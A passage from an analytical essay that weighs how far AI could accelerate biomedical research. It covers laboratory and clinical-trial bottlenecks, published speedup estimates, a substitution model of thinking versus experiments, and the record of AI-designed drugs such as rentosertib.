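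That could happen, but someone would first have to show that the 99% figure was true. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 correct predictions in a row to rule out an error rate above 1%, and each would have to be checked against what happened in people. Researchers could use drugs that have already been through trials, provided the AI had not learned the results during training. Even then, a new kind of drug might behave differently.

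The same reader argued that if every patient is perfectly healthy a few months after treatment, nobody will need a 15-year study. This is a good argument about whether a drug works. With the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, doctors can tell 12 weeks after treatment ends whether the virus is gone. But some of the boys who received Skysona developed blood cancer years after treatment, so good early results don't show that a treatment is safe.

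Amodei told Patel he worries that AI could find drugs so quickly that the approval process "will get jammed up". He wants regulators to ask for less when a drug's benefit is large and obvious. Hiring more reviewers could also shorten the backlog, because the delay would be institutional rather than biological.

### The pace of the laboratory

McCarty focuses on an earlier stage, laboratory experiments. He thinks their speed is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because it limits how many ideas anyone can test. Biologists have to run experiments because they cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, and they don't know what hundreds of the bacterium's roughly 4,400 genes do.

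Many scientists hope to replace some of those experiments with a virtual cell, a computer model that accurately simulates a living one. McCarty shares this hope but argues that computation alone cannot build one. Most methods record a cell at a single moment, but modeling how cells change requires measurements over time. AI would make those measurements more useful, but researchers would still have to collect them.

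Cheaper materials would help. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10 now, but it has hardly fallen since 2020. Another hundredfold drop would let laboratories test many more designs at once, though each test would take as long as before.

Robots may also struggle with unexpected problems. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project was failing. A chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A very capable AI might have suspected the gasket within a day, but only if a person or a sensor had noticed the oily film it left.

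### An estimate of 2 to 100 times

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to quantify how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They divided the research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Eight are mainly mental, and one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They then searched studies from the five years to March 2025 for measured speedups and found 20 figures in 16 publications.

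Most of the speedups were either below threefold or very high. AI helped people finish professional writing 1.7 times as fast, and a robot made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. One system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the lower group to estimate that current AI could double the speed of both mental and physical work, and the higher group to estimate that future AI could do mental work up to 100 times as fast and physical work up to 25 times as fast.

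In the hypothetical three-year project, doubling the speed of both the mental work and the laboratory work cuts the time from 36 months to 19.5. If AI does the mental work 100 times as fast but the laboratory work doesn't speed up, the project still takes just over a year. The tenfold speedup described earlier requires the highest estimates for both.

These estimates are probably too high for whole projects. The largest figures come from single tasks in favorable conditions, and studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. Some figures also measure throughput rather than elapsed time, such as the 2,000 bacterial colonies a robot can isolate in an hour.

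The eight senior researchers who answered the survey were doubtful too. All seven who rated experiment design thought the estimate was too high, as did seven of eight for carrying out experiments and seven of eight for coming up with hypotheses. They found the figures more believable for paperwork. Four of seven considered a hundredfold speedup of ethics approval plausible, and four of eight said the same about writing papers. All eight thought that the time other scientists need to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

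Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they answered before the results in mathematics. Those results make it seem less likely that AI will be slow to come up with hypotheses, but they give no reason to expect faster experiments.

The researchers' own projects are a better test than the hypothetical one. They took 72 months on average, about 52 for mental work and 20 for experiments. If a quarter of the experimental time was unavoidable waiting, as in the example, the total would fall to about six months under the highest estimates, a twelvefold speedup. If half of it was waiting, the total would be 11 months and the speedup less than sevenfold. The survey didn't measure how much of the experimental time was waiting, which affects the total more than whether AI thinks 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people.

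### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists treat this as a question about substitutes. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that even if AI automates most of the economy, the essential tasks that are hardest to improve may still limit growth. A formula that economists often use for such problems can be applied to research:

R = [½T<sup>ρ</sup> + ½E<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

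R is the rate of progress, T the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimenting, all compared with today. Weighting thinking and experiments equally, at one half each, is an assumption. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows what happens if thinking increases and experiments don't.

| Elasticity (σ) | Progress with 100 times as much thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
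|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. Amodei's tenfold speedup would then be impossible without more experiments. At 0.8 it would take about 4,000 times as much thinking, and at 1 it would take 100 times as much. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, economists use a related formula, the square root of T times E.)

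Nobody can estimate the right elasticity from past data with much confidence. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it for AI research, where experiments are computer runs that are easy to count. They got about 2.6 with one version of their model and near zero with another. Biology experiments vary far more, so an estimate for biology would be even less reliable.

The elasticity probably rises with time. An AI can't do much this month to shorten a year-long mouse experiment, but over ten years it might find a cell test that replaces the mice. Amodei himself expects physical limits to hold AI back at first and AI to find ways around many of them later. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI would add so much research effort that a century of technological progress could happen within a decade.

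The formula leaves out the order of experiments. It treats ten experiments as ten times as good as one, even if each has to wait for the result of the one before.

### How many rounds fit into ten years?

If an experiment takes two years from start to result, a laboratory can complete five rounds of learning in ten years, whether it tests ten candidates in each round or ten thousand. The table assumes a problem that takes ten rounds to solve and leaves out any time between rounds.

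| | Time per round | Rounds needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 years | 10 | 20 years |
| AI halves the latency | 1 year | 10 | 10 years |
| AI chooses better experiments | 2 years | 5 | 10 years |
| Both | 1 year | 5 | 5 years |

Testing more candidates in each round also helps, but less than proportionally. Suppose the candidates in each round vary around the previous winner in a bell curve, and the experiment always identifies the best. The best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the previous winner, so five rounds bring an improvement of 7.7 standard deviations. With 1,000 candidates per round, the improvement is 16.2. Halving the time each round takes allows ten rounds of ten candidates, which bring 15.4. Testing a hundred times as many candidates per round therefore helps only slightly more than doubling the number of rounds.

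Researchers can sometimes replace successive rounds of experiments with parallel ones. If they know that one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, they can switch off all 1,000 at once in separate dishes and have the answer in a single round. This doesn't work when they need earlier results to list the candidates.

A laboratory could still save time by guessing results and starting the next experiments early. Suppose each experiment can turn out in ten ways, and each result calls for a different next experiment. To finish five rounds in the time of one, the laboratory would have to start all 11,111 possible experiments at once. An AI that could narrow each result to the two most likely would reduce that to 31. If the true result was among those two 90% of the time, the 31 experiments would include the right five-round sequence about two times in three.

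This may be the best argument for a large speedup, because better predictions can save waiting time as well as effort. But 31 dishes of cells are much easier to arrange than 31 two-year clinical trials, most of which would be unnecessary. Giving patients drugs that probably won't work would also be hard to justify. Guessing ahead is impossible when the next round needs something the last one produces, such as the offspring of a particular cow.

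Amodei's forecast is therefore easier to believe for some parts of biology than for others. A week-long cell experiment could be run about 520 times in sequence over ten years, so the quality of the ideas may well be the main limit. A mouse lifespan study could be run only three times in the same period. AI could plausibly make a century's worth of laboratory discoveries in a decade, but it is unlikely to prove in that time that a century's worth of treatments prevent slow diseases. That would require trustworthy surrogate endpoints, which also take time to validate.

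### AI-designed drugs so far

The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find the target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that it took 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, which normally takes at least five or six years.

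The rest went at a more ordinary pace. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021, and the first volunteer took it that November. A phase 2 trial began in mid-2023 and produced its first results in November 2024. Insilico announced the phase 3 trial in July 2026 (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and reported on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

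The project therefore took about seven years to reach phase 3, and the stage that AI shortened most took only a year and a half of that. If that stage had taken five or six years, the total would have been 10.5 to 11.5 years, so the project reached phase 3 about one and a half times as fast. Twenty-two months passed between the first phase 2 results and the first phase 3 dose, although patients in the phase 2 trial had taken the drug for only 12 weeks.

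The phase 2 trial had 71 patients. The 18 on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that their confidence intervals overlapped. Phase 3 trials in this disease usually measure lung capacity over a year. If Insilico's trial does too, and enrollment takes the average 508 days, the last patient will finish in early 2029.

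Insilico calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it is the first for AI in general depends on what counts as an AI-driven drug. Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers used physical simulation and machine learning, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Transformer, a news site about AI, objects to people in Silicon Valley crediting AI for a cancer vaccine that entered phase 1 in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Older, specialized AI could still have contributed to the vaccine, but people use the AI label loosely.

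Other AI drugs have failed in familiar ways. DSP-1181, which Exscientia and its partner designed in under 12 months, entered human trials in 2020 but never got beyond phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment missed its efficacy goals in a phase 2 trial in 2023. In 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit did not last.

Counts of many drugs show a similar pattern. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2, which is about the usual rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years, which he calls a substantial advantage over similar companies that did not use AI. In phase 2 the AI-enabled drugs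 did about as well as the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare.

Roland regards the phase 2 result as good news, because it suggests that AI isn't simply pushing bad drugs through phase 1. But the comparison rests on a small sample, because IQVIA checked each program's use of AI by hand. Most of the programs used AI to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew, and such drugs may be more likely to succeed anyway. Companies built around AI may also differ from other small companies in money, staff or choice of disease. Passing phase 1 also partly reflects a company's own decision to continue, and a young company with one promising drug has a strong reason to do so.

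Even a real advantage in phase 1 would not change much. The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of all drugs pass this phase. If that rose to 75% and the later phases stayed the same, the share of drugs that pass all three would rise from about 6.4% to 6.8%. Most drugs fail in phase 2, where companies find out whether they chose the right target, and AI has not yet shown a clear benefit there.

There is also no sign yet of faster trials across the industry, where development times grew in 2025. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a claim by Formation Bio, an AI company that buys drugs and runs the trials itself, that it can save up to 50% of a trial's time. The company speeds up recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis, but doesn't shorten the treatment period. A 50% saving would be a twofold speedup, which is possible because it is below the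 2.9-fold ceiling for an average phase 3 trial. But the company would have to remove about three-quarters of the combined time before the last participant enters and after the last visit, and it has a commercial interest in the claim.

Perrigo also notes that the FDA still approves only about 50 new drugs a year. This is weak evidence against AI speeding up drug development, because most drugs approved now entered human trials before today's AI existed. A drug designed by AI this month that enters trials in 2027 would reach the market around 2034 if it took seven years, the recent median for drugs in expedited programs.
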